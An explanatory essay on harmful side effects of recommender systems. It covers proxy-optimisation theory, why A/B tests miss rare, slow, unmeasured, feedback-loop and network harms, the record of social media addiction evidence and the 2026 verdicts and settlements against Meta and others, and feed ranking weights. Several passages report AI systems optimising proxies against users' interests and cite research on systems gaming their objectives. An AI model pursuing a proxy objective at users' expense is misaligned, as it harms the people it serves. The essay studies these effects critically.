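# Side effects of AI systems used worldwide: why they appear after release and how to catch them earlier

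## Why side effects appear only after release

Designers build or train an AI system to increase some quantity, called its objective, such as minutes watched on a video app. A side effect is a result of pursuing the objective that the objective does not measure. If the app's users watch more and sleep less as a result, the lost sleep is a side effect. Many side effects are trivial and some are welcome. The harmful ones often become apparent only after millions of people have used the released system for months or years.

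Most of what researchers know about such cases comes from recommender systems, software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will do. Social media feeds, music playlists and shopping suggestions depend on them. The predictions draw on engagement, which is recorded user activity such as clicks, comments, watch time and return visits. Engagement serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people actually want. Outside computing, governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare, and schools use test scores as a proxy for education.

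Companies usually decide whether to change a recommender system by running an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users a different version of the product and compares the groups. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the working knowledge of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. The product therefore changes thousands of times after its first release, each time after a short test, and any of these changes can introduce a side effect.

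A system is misaligned when it pursues an objective that departs from the interests of the people it affects. The term does not imply intent. A recommender system may keep people awake because training adjusts it towards whatever went with more watch time in past data, which may include late-night viewing. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes the alignment problem as the gap between what designers want and the proxy the system learns from, and notes that optimising an incomplete criterion can be enough to cause failure, without deliberate deception.

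In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) uses "functional misalignment" to describe recommender systems that work as designed, predicting behaviour well, but do not serve the human goals behind the predictions. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person, so software trained to predict behaviour comes to rely on them. The software's recommendations then change people's behaviour, which becomes its new training data. On this account, the feedback loop produces effects across millions of people, such as polarisation, that no single recommendation would. Better prediction does not solve the problem, because a system that perfectly forecasts what will hold a person's attention may still leave that person worse off. The paper draws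 on earlier studies and adds no new measurements, and Lerman grants that researchers still dispute how far social media causes poor mental health. The framework explains how harm could arise without malice or malfunction, but not how much harm there is.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

In a toy example, a person has nine units of time and energy to divide among content, sleep and friends. The value of a division is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. This gives each activity diminishing returns, so the first unit of sleep adds more value than the fifth. The person uses an app whose objective counts only content, so the app keeps drawing units towards content.

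| Content | Sleep | Friends | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Content rises with each row. Total value also rises at first, reaching 5.2 at the equal split, but then drops to 3.0 when content gets all nine units. A company that checked its product after the first step would have seen both the proxy and the person's welfare improve. This toy example shows only the direction of the loss. Value can't fall without limit here, because even the worst division of the nine units is worth 3.0.

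*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a harsher result in a more general model. In the model, people value L attributes of the world and want more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so it eventually becomes impossible to raise them all at once. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The designers give the system a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the system then changes the world step by step to push the proxy towards its maximum.

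If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. To see why, suppose the proxy omits sleep and sleep is still above its floor. The system could then raise the proxy further by lowering sleep a little and spending the freed resources on something the proxy covers, so the process has not settled.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable, if the floor is high. For total value to become arbitrarily low, the model needs two conditions:

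- For any level of value, the set of states that are both affordable and worth at least that much must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, a big enough push in any direction makes the world either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy must have a sufficiently low floor, so that it can become very bad before it stops getting worse.

If compactness holds, then for any level of value, however low, a low enough floor guarantees that continued optimisation ends at or below that level, whichever J attributes the proxy contains and whatever method the system uses. Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns. For example, it holds when value and cost are both sums of separate terms, the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and the cost of a further unit never approaches zero.

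Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed begins in chronological or random order, with diversity and well-being high, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes this proxy, total value rises for a while, flattens, and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes in the proxy.

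How far this applies to the real world is debatable. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), raises two objections. First, the theorem describes what would happen if floors were very low, and they may not be. Neth gives an example that satisfies compactness, but where optimising the proxy leaves people slightly better off because the neglected attribute reaches its floor early. Second, compactness excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level, although proxies can also fail when there is a limit to how bad things get. Neth's replacement condition is more plausible. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. When this holds, optimising to completion leaves people worse off than before. The toy case meets this condition, because the person starts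 at 5.0 and no division without sleep is worth more than 4.2. Giving up the stronger theorem means giving up the claim of unlimited harm, but a company that wants to avoid hurting its users hardly needs that claim.

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy does not remove the problem either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include everything people value and get only the trade-offs wrong. In their example, a restaurant system trained to pursue both meals served and customer satisfaction may end up sacrificing satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In the toy case, a proxy that includes all three goods but weights content three times as heavily as the others puts 7.4 units into content, for a total value of 4.5. A related error is to reward a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means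 as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which a small reward of this kind keeps a system at the means forever. These results prove that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say they have not shown how likely training is to produce one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most documented cases of gamed objectives have been benign and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective, but they expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable.

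The original model also points to changing the objective as the remedy. An attribute's sensitivity is the value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase requires. In the first row of the table, the sensitivity of content is 0.50 and that of sleep is 0.25, so more content is a good use of resources. By the fourth row, content has dropped to 0.19 and sleep has risen to 0.50, so the same proxy that was right at the start is now wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy covers the J most sensitive attributes, small gains in the proxy are gains in total value, and people can repeat such steps by replacing the proxy whenever the ranking changes. Updating helps because a neglected attribute becomes more sensitive as it declines, and so enters the proxy before it reaches its minimum. The proof assumes that the system lowers a neglected attribute only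 to free resources for one in the proxy, and that it changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to respond.

Neth notes that picking the most sensitive attributes requires measuring all of them, and designers used a proxy because they could not do that. A more modest fallback is to keep an overall sense of whether things are getting better or worse, and to stop when they get worse. Even that requires somebody to notice the decline, and there are at least five reasons why nobody may notice it before release, or for a long time afterward. The harm may be rare, slow, or unmeasured, the feedback loop may create it, or it may arise only when most people use the product.

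### Rare harms

Some people are far more vulnerable than others to the same feed. Lerman cites evidence that recommendation algorithms on short-video platforms show users at risk of eating disorders more material about extreme dieting. These users are a small minority, so a panel of testers may include few or none of them.

Drug researchers have long faced the same problem and have a simple calculation for it. If a company tries a product on n people and the true rate of some harm is π, the chance of seeing no case is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no case, π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this exact formula for small clinical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the result is almost exactly 3/n for all but small samples, which is why the calculation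 is called the "rule of three".

If a test with 10,000 people finds no cases of a side effect, the upper limit on the side effect's rate is about 3 in 10,000. For a service with 1.2 billion users, that is 360,000 people. The test result is consistent with any number of affected users from zero up to that limit.

The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, and the limit is higher for them because they contain fewer testers. If 500 of the 10,000 testers are teenagers and none of them comes to harm, the limit for teenagers is 3 in 500, or 6 in 1,000, which is twenty times the limit for the whole panel. These limits hold only if the testers resemble the eventual users and the company would have recognised a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of "no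 serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

### Slow harms

Facebook assigned a random group of users to a feed whose ranking formula had fewer terms for content quality. Removing the terms that lowered the ranking of clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements had the largest effect. After one month, these users were more active by most metrics and were shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users, so a test of ordinary length would have favoured the worse feed.

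The music service Pandora provides a second case. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups that heard different amounts of advertising, and kept the groups fixed for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the advertisements as a month-long experiment would have suggested, according to a seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019). A month was too short because people do not give up a habit as soon as it begins to annoy them.

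Short tests usually predict the longer-run results that platforms measure. Sigerson and colleagues, who report the Facebook case, found broad agreement among their experts that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that published accounts overstate the problem because reversals make better stories. A review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including changes to content quality. Two months is also a short time for changes in someone's sleep or mood to build up, and the long-run results that platforms track are business results such as retention and revenue. There is good evidence that a two-week test predicts next quarter's activity, but these comparisons don't show whether it predicts anything about health.

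### Harms that nobody measures

A test can run for years on a hundred million people and still miss a harm that no one records. A user who watches until two in the morning adds to watch time, but no log records the lost sleep. Compulsive use looks much like enthusiasm in engagement data. Use is compulsive when a person has trouble limiting it even though it harms their sleep, work, school or mood.

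Tests tend to miss the same effects that the objective leaves out, because those effects are hard to measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content feed with four attributes, advertising revenue is straightforward to measure, engagement quality and diversity are difficult, and community well-being is "extremely challenging". The designers therefore leave well-being out of the proxy, and they are likely to leave it out of the results they check after an A/B test for the same reason. Sigerson and colleagues' standard problem is to predict how many people will use a platform daily six months from now, given seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits. Both the inputs and the predicted outcome are measures of engagement, so an accurate prediction can still give the company no information about users' sleep.

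### Harms that the feedback loop creates

Engineers often evaluate a new recommender system offline, before any user sees it, by checking how well it predicts choices in a fixed set of stored records. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) explains that this evaluation leaves out the feedback loop, because the reactions the new system would provoke never return to it as data.

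Once the loop runs, it can produce results that nobody could have predicted from the content. In the 2006 MusicLab experiment, which Lerman uses as an illustration, participants evaluated songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to do well early moved up the list, where more people saw and downloaded them. A few songs ended far ahead of the rest, but these songs varied widely between identical set-ups. Quality, as judged by a control group, predicted popularity poorly. The ranking used no personalisation or machine learning, so a simple popularity list is enough to start a loop.

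Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated the feedback loop between users and several recommender systems, starting from real Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm. Each simulated person takes an item from the system's list with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently, and the system retrains on the results at regular intervals. When the researchers held that probability fixed and followed the same people over time, those people's consumption became less varied under every system and in both datasets. Comparing only the final states of runs with different probabilities gave the opposite impression, because people who relied more on recommendations seemed to consume a wider variety of items.

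The samples were small (1,021 shoppers and 366 listeners), and a formula generated the independent choices. Narrower taste in music is also a mild outcome, if it is a harm at all. The simulation is still a useful warning that measuring a system with a feedback loop at a single moment can give the wrong direction for an effect, even when every number is correct.

### Harms that need most people to use the product

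A product can also hurt people by being popular. Social media had 5.24 billion active users in late 2025. Someone who stays off a platform that all their friends use misses invitations and news. This harm doesn't exist when the platform launches, but it grows with every new member.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students knew that a real offer might follow. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to quit alone, but $39 when they learned that the researchers would ask the other participants at their university to quit too. The researchers also asked what students would pay, or need to receive, for all participants on campus to quit together, themselves included. Although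 TikTok users wanted payment to quit alone, they would pay $24 on average for everyone in the group to quit.

The result for Instagram is similar but weaker. Users wanted $47 to quit alone and would pay $6 for everybody to quit, and 46% put a negative value on the platform, against 60% for TikTok. As a check, the researchers asked about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5% of respondents would rather live in a world without it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), the academic version of the study, finds that the platforms' effect on welfare is positive on the standard measure but negative once the calculation includes the cost to people who do not use them. College students are heavy users and may differ from children and older adults, so the dollar figures may not apply to everyone.

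An ordinary A/B test cannot detect this kind of harm. It changes the product for some users and compares them with others, but nearly all the friends of both groups still use the platform, so the pressure to join is equally strong in both groups and cancels out. To find it, researchers have to vary how many people around a person use the product, or at least ask about that situation, as Bursztyn and colleagues did. The harm doesn't exist before release because nobody yet has a reason to fear missing out.

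## Social media addiction: what was known and when

Social media addiction is the common and legal name for severe compulsive use of social media. The main medical manuals do not recognise it as a diagnosis, so people who use the term do not always mean the same thing. Few side effects of AI systems are as well documented, because lawsuits have forced companies to hand over internal research and messages. These documents show that employees saw signs of compulsive use years before their companies accepted limits on it that a teenager could not dismiss with a tap, so the difficulty of detecting harm was not the only cause of delay.

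### A new objective and new features

Until 2012, YouTube's recommender system mainly optimised for clicks. Uploaders learned to attract clicks with misleading titles and thumbnails, and viewers often left after a few seconds. In March 2012 the company began to favour recommendations that kept people watching, and in October it did the same for search results. Cristos Goodrow, a senior YouTube engineer who argued for the change, later wrote that views immediately dropped by 20%. YouTube kept the new objective because its managers thought watch time better reflected what viewers valued.

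People noticed that the old proxy neglected something and replaced it, which is roughly what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. The new proxy dealt with misleading thumbnails but still left out users' sleep. YouTube's managers then set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level when they set it, and reached it that October. Nothing in Goodrow's account suggests that the engineers in 2012 expected the change to harm anyone.

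Other designers were removing the points where people tend to stop. In 2006 Aza Raskin designed endless scrolling, in which new items load as the reader nears the bottom, so the page never ends. Facebook began to play videos automatically in its feed in 2013, and in 2015 YouTube made it the default for another video to start when one ended. Users who once had to decide to continue at the end of a page or video now had to decide to stop. Notifications bring back people who have already stopped.

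All these features tend to increase engagement, so A/B tests usually favour them. They are also convenient, so it is hard to infer a motive from the design alone. Raskin told the BBC in 2018 that he had not set out to addict people and felt guilty about the result.

### Warnings from insiders

In February 2013 Tristan Harris, then a product manager at Google, which owns YouTube, sent colleagues a slide presentation urging them to minimise distraction and respect users' attention. It spread to thousands of employees. Google gave Harris a role thinking about design ethics, but he left at the end of 2015 and later said the products had changed little.

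Former insiders then warned the public. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said at an event in November 2017 that the people who built the platform had asked how to take up as much of users' time and attention as possible. He said they understood that they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology and did it anyway. Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on YouTube's recommender system, told the Guardian in February 2018 that watch time had been the priority and that the team had treated everything else as a distraction. Both men had left years earlier and neither offered measurements of harm, so their statements are better evidence of the builders' aims than of the effects on users.

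In December 2017 Facebook researchers David Ginsberg and Moira Burke wrote on the company's website that people who spend a lot of time passively reading posts report feeling worse afterwards, while people who exchange messages and comments with friends tend to feel better. The next month Facebook changed its feed's ranking formula to favour such exchanges. YouTube introduced an optional reminder to take a break in May 2018, and in August Facebook and Instagram added a page showing users how long they had spent on the app, with an optional daily reminder. Users could ignore these reminders, and the reminders did not change the recommender systems' objectives.

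### The Instagram research disclosed in 2021

In 2019 and 2020 researchers at Instagram, which Facebook owns, surveyed and interviewed teenagers about the app. Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, copied their slides and thousands of other internal documents, which the Wall Street Journal began reporting on in September 2021. According to one slide from 2019, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. A research manager told colleagues that teenagers often felt addicted and knew that what they saw was bad for their mental health but felt unable to stop.

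Facebook answered that the newspaper had misread the research. The "one in three" referred only to girls who already had body image problems. Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, added that on 11 of 12 issues, teenage girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Some of the studies were also small. These are fair corrections to the size of the effect, but they do not refute the finding on body image. Teenagers who say they feel unable to stop using an app are also describing compulsive use, even if the app helps them with other issues.

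In November 2021 the Journal reported on internal surveys in which Facebook's researchers estimated that about one in eight users, or around 360 million people, used the platform compulsively, in ways that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. A team working on users' well-being had proposed remedies, and the company adopted some of them before closing the team in late 2019. Survey answers depend heavily on how researchers word the questions, and these can't show that Facebook caused the problems users reported. But the company had this measure of the harm two years before the public saw it.

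In October 2021 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, told chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and other senior managers in writing that surveys found far more bad experiences among users than the app's reporting tools recorded. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later that month, had already paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13, but it left most of the features that people blamed for compulsive use unchanged. In September 2024 the company introduced Teen Accounts, which apply protective settings automatically. Child safety experts and some former employees call Meta's safety features little more than window dressing, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

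### The states' suit and the unsealed documents

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, opened an investigation after the newspaper reports. In October 2023, dozens of states sued Meta together in federal court, and nine other attorneys general filed in their own courts. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026) sorts the states' allegations into three groups: that Meta deceived the public about the risks of its platforms, that it used features that cause compulsive use in minors, and that it collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

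Plaintiffs emphasize features because Section 230, a US law from 1996, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They try to show that the harm came from the company's own choices, such as autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling, or from what it told the public.

Courts have since unsealed many of the documents behind the complaints. According to the states, Meta staff proposed in 2019 to ban image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and Zuckerberg overruled them in 2020, saying that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. In a November 2025 brief, lawyers for school districts and other plaintiffs quoted an Instagram researcher telling colleagues that "IG is a drug" and described an unpublished Meta study of what happened when people stopped using its platforms. Meta replied that the plaintiffs had picked misleading quotations.

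Some of TikTok's records became public by accident in October 2024, when reporters at NPR and Kentucky Public Radio found that they could read blacked-out passages in Kentucky's complaint against the company. According to those passages, TikTok had tested a tool that prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use, and average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The company's managers therefore knew that a measure they offered as a safeguard cut use by little more than 1%. TikTok said that the news reports took old documents out of context.

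That complaint is partly fair. Plaintiffs' lawyers read millions of pages and quote the most damaging ones, and a joke between two researchers is poor evidence of company policy. The TikTok test and the Instagram surveys are stronger evidence because their results do not depend on anyone's tone.

### The verdicts of 2026

Juries heard the evidence for the first time in early 2026, and two of them found against Meta within two days.

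On 24 March a jury in New Mexico decided that Meta had knowingly harmred children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. The jury found thousands of violations of state law, which were counted separately and brought the penalty to $375 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The penalty covers sexual exploitation as well as harm to mental health, so it isn't for addiction alone.

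Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase of the case himself and on 6 August ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Most of that money will go to treatment services for young people, the Associated Press reported in *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The judge also ordered changes to the product in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal. The $25 billion New Mexico penalty from October belongs to a different case, over what Meta told users about data privacy and hate speech.

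The Los Angeles case concerned one person, a 20-year-old woman who said that compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube since early childhood had caused her depression and anxiety. On 25 March the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn her of the dangers. The jurors split ten to two on every question, according to Good Morning America. A civil verdict in California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree.

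The jury awarded $6 million, made up of $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Meta's share of the compensation is 70%, so its total is $4.2 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict, and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

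The woman's case was a bellwether, a test case chosen from a large group so that both sides can see how juries react. Thousands of similar suits were waiting, but no other individual's case has produced a verdict. A 15-year-old from Florida was due to go to trial on 27 July. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and then dropped his claims against Meta without any payment from it. His lawyers cited the strain of a several-week trial and the success of the wider litigation. The first school district with a trial date settled with all the companies.

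The second Los Angeles trial, planned for the autumn, was to cover two young women's claims against Meta and Snap. S.J., 16, and K.D.B., 18, said they had begun watching YouTube as early as age 3 and joined the other platforms at around 9. They said features such as autoplay and endless scrolling caused habits that led to depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube.

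Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with K.D.B. on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. On 2 November, the plaintiffs' lawyers announced that Snap, the only remaining defendant, had also settled, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The trial therefore ended without a verdict.

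These settlements are weak evidence of whether the products caused the plaintiffs' illnesses. A company may pay to avoid an expensive trial it expects to win, and a teenager may accept money, or drop a strong claim, to avoid weeks of questioning about her health. The courts' only finding on individual harm is a jury's finding about one woman, which is under appeal.

### The August settlement

In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Meta's attempt to end the states' federal case. She found that the two sides disputed facts that a trial would have to settle, including whether Meta had deceived the public and whether its design was harmful, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August with four of the states: California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. The jury was advisory, so the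 judge would have made the final decision.

Béjar testified in the first week that Meta consistently put profit before safety. Béjar said its designers focused on how often and how long people used the products, even when this damaged users' mental well-being. The two sides announced a settlement on 26 August, in the second week of a trial expected to last six. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun defending the company's record, but Zuckerberg had not yet testified.

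News reports give the settlement's value as either $17 billion or $18 billion. The smaller figure is for the main agreement, under which 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories will share up to $17.1 billion. The larger figure, which Meta uses, also includes Texas's separate settlement of just over $1 billion.

Both figures include money that Meta must pay only under certain conditions. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the unconditional part at about $12.7 billion, spread over ten years. The other $5.3 billion or so depends on YouTube and TikTok each adopting a one-hour daily limit, a block on night-time use and age checks, and each paying a matching sum. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, gives the unconditional part as at least $12 billion, apparently because that figure excludes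 Texas.

Even if Meta paid the full $18 billion over the ten years, each year's share would be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. The states had asked for much more. Calvert cites roughly $200 billion for the four states in the Oakland trial. Meta warned in a court filing that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely or impossible.

The judge approved the main agreement after questioning the lawyers on its details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Early reports call it "proposed" because they appeared earlier that day, before the hearing. Meta accepted restrictions on teenagers' use and an independent auditor, but it did not admit wrongdoing. Under the agreement, individuals, schools and school districts can continue their own suits.

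New Mexico stayed out because it had already won its case. Florida is still suing, and its attorney general called the payments "peanuts". In September TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Keller considers TikTok's promises about its product weaker than Meta's, and objects that both agreements were negotiated privately, giving the public, including the children affected, no real chance to challenge the terms.

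Because the Oakland trial stopped early, no court has ruled on the states' central claim that Meta knew its platforms were harming children and hid it. The New Mexico jury accepted a similar claim under that state's law. Meta denies it.

### Was the harm a side effect?

"Side effect" here covers both foreseen and unforeseen results, although the term may sound like an excuse because people often use it for accidents. A drug company that knows its pill causes bleeding still lists bleeding as a side effect and has a duty to warn patients. The Los Angeles jury's finding on failure to warn follows similar reasoning.

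Blame depends partly on what people knew at the time. The earliest harm seems to have been unforeseen. Raskin wanted to make pages easier to read, and YouTube's engineers wanted to stop rewarding misleading thumbnails. Employees were discussing the risk in general terms by 2013 at Google and by 2017 at Facebook. From 2019, Instagram's researchers had accounts from teenagers who said they felt addicted. The company kept the main features in place for years after that, so the evidence best supports the conclusion that managers foresaw the harm and tolerated it.

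Surveys do not prove cause. Teenagers may blame Instagram for their unhappiness without Instagram having caused it, and an executive relied on this gap in the filter decision. Meta's defenders can reasonably argue that the company did not know of the harm with the confidence a good experiment would give. That is a weaker argument for leaving the product alone, since Meta was well placed to run the experiments that would have settled the question. Punishing only companies with incriminating research would also discourage other companies from doing any.

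The Los Angeles jury seems to have reached a similar view. Negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care, but California allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. According to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), the jurors decided that the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

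That finding combines an intention to hook people with indifference to what happened next. The two need separate treatment because compulsive use probably adds to watch time, which is the platform's objective, while lost sleep and depression do not. If every user could stop when they wished to, watch time would probably fall, because some of it comes from people who want to stop and can't. It would not fall if the platform could hold everybody's attention for just as long without anyone losing sleep or becoming depressed.

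Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Judge Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution. The comparison fits depression and lost sleep better than compulsive use, because a factory could sell just as many goods without polluting, whereas ending compulsive use would reduce the time people spend on the platforms.

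This does not prove that managers set out to make people compulsive. Training can produce that result without anyone intending it, and the companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. Parker's account is the most direct evidence of intention, but it concerns Facebook's early years, and he gave it long after leaving the company. None of the verdicts rests on a finding that a company wanted children to be ill. "Side effect" is an accurate name for the damage to health, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the companies were unaware of the danger after 2019.

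### How long the responses took

The table pairs each signal with a notable later response, either a product change or a legal action, though smaller steps sometimes came sooner. Facebook changed its ranking formula within about a month, but every other response in the table took about two years or more.

| Signal | Date | Who held it | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's presentation on distraction | February 2013 | Google staff | Optional break reminders on YouTube, May 2018 | 5 years |
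| Facebook's post linking passive use to low mood | December 2017 | Facebook, then the public | Ranking change favouring exchanges between friends, January 2018 | About 1 month |
| Instagram research on body image and feeling addicted | 2019 | Instagram researchers and managers | Teen Accounts, September 2024 | About 5 years |
| Estimate that one user in eight used Facebook compulsively | By 2021 | Facebook researchers | Court-enforced time limits, August 2026, for teenagers only | About 5 years or more |
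| Press reports on the Instagram research | September 2021 | The public and state governments | States' suit, October 2023 | 2 years |
| Béjar's message about unreported bad experiences | October 2021 | Meta's senior managers | Teen Accounts, September 2024 | 3 years |
| TikTok's test showing that its 60-minute prompt barely reduced use | By October 2024 | TikTok, then the public | Settlement with Alabama, September 2026 | About 2 years or more |

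## Listing what the objective leaves out

A team can start looking for side effects before its product has any users. It first writes the objective as a formula, with every weight filled in, and then lists what matters to users and other people but is missing from the formula. This requires no data, only a few days of work by people who know different things about the product.

### The ranking formula

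Most social media feeds rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions. For each post that a user might see, software estimates the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is that action's weight. The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed. Twitter (now X) published its weights in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* calls this the first such disclosure by a major platform. X still describes its final score as a weighted combination of predictions.

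Weights can also be negative. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the company's public code from late 2026, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for a tap on "not interested", so one expected "not interested" cancels almost 79 expected likes.

Companies have a practical reason to rank by engagement. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, there is no good way to connect the choice of a single post to a long-term goal such as keeping users happy. But companies can see within moments whether a user clicked or commented on each post shown.

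The choice of weights can matter more than anything about the posts. In this example a like always has a weight of 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 4% | 4% | 0.08 | 0.64 |

Post A ranks higher when likes and comments have equal weight, but post B ranks higher once a comment is worth more than two likes. Suppose A is a photo of a friend's new dog and B is an insult aimed at a politician. The comments under B may be furious, but the formula adds the same amount for a furious comment as for a kind one. A list of what the formula omits could begin with the tone of the comments, whether the post is true, and whether the user was glad to have seen it.

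### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook raised the weight of comments in January 2018, partly to benefit its users. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family. The company's researchers had just linked passive reading with low mood, and Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result of the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe a second motive, found in internal memos, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and managers feared that people would eventually stop using the service.

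The new measure, "meaningful social interactions", gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points according to how close the two people were. Staff built the first version in just over a month, CNN reported, and asked in an internal note how they could use "rigorous research and science" to choose the weights in that time. Facebook replied that a good deal of research had gone into the measure and that it had tested several versions before launch.

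The change worked in some ways. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments were declining more slowly, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. People found posts from close friends more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped.

Publishers and politicians had also adapted. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that the company's divisive posts now spread far better than its other work. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Both had reasons to blame Facebook, and a Facebook spokesman said partisan divisions had been growing since long before the platform existed. Stronger evidence comes from Facebook's own data scientists, who found that misinformation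 and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts and wrote in a memo that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

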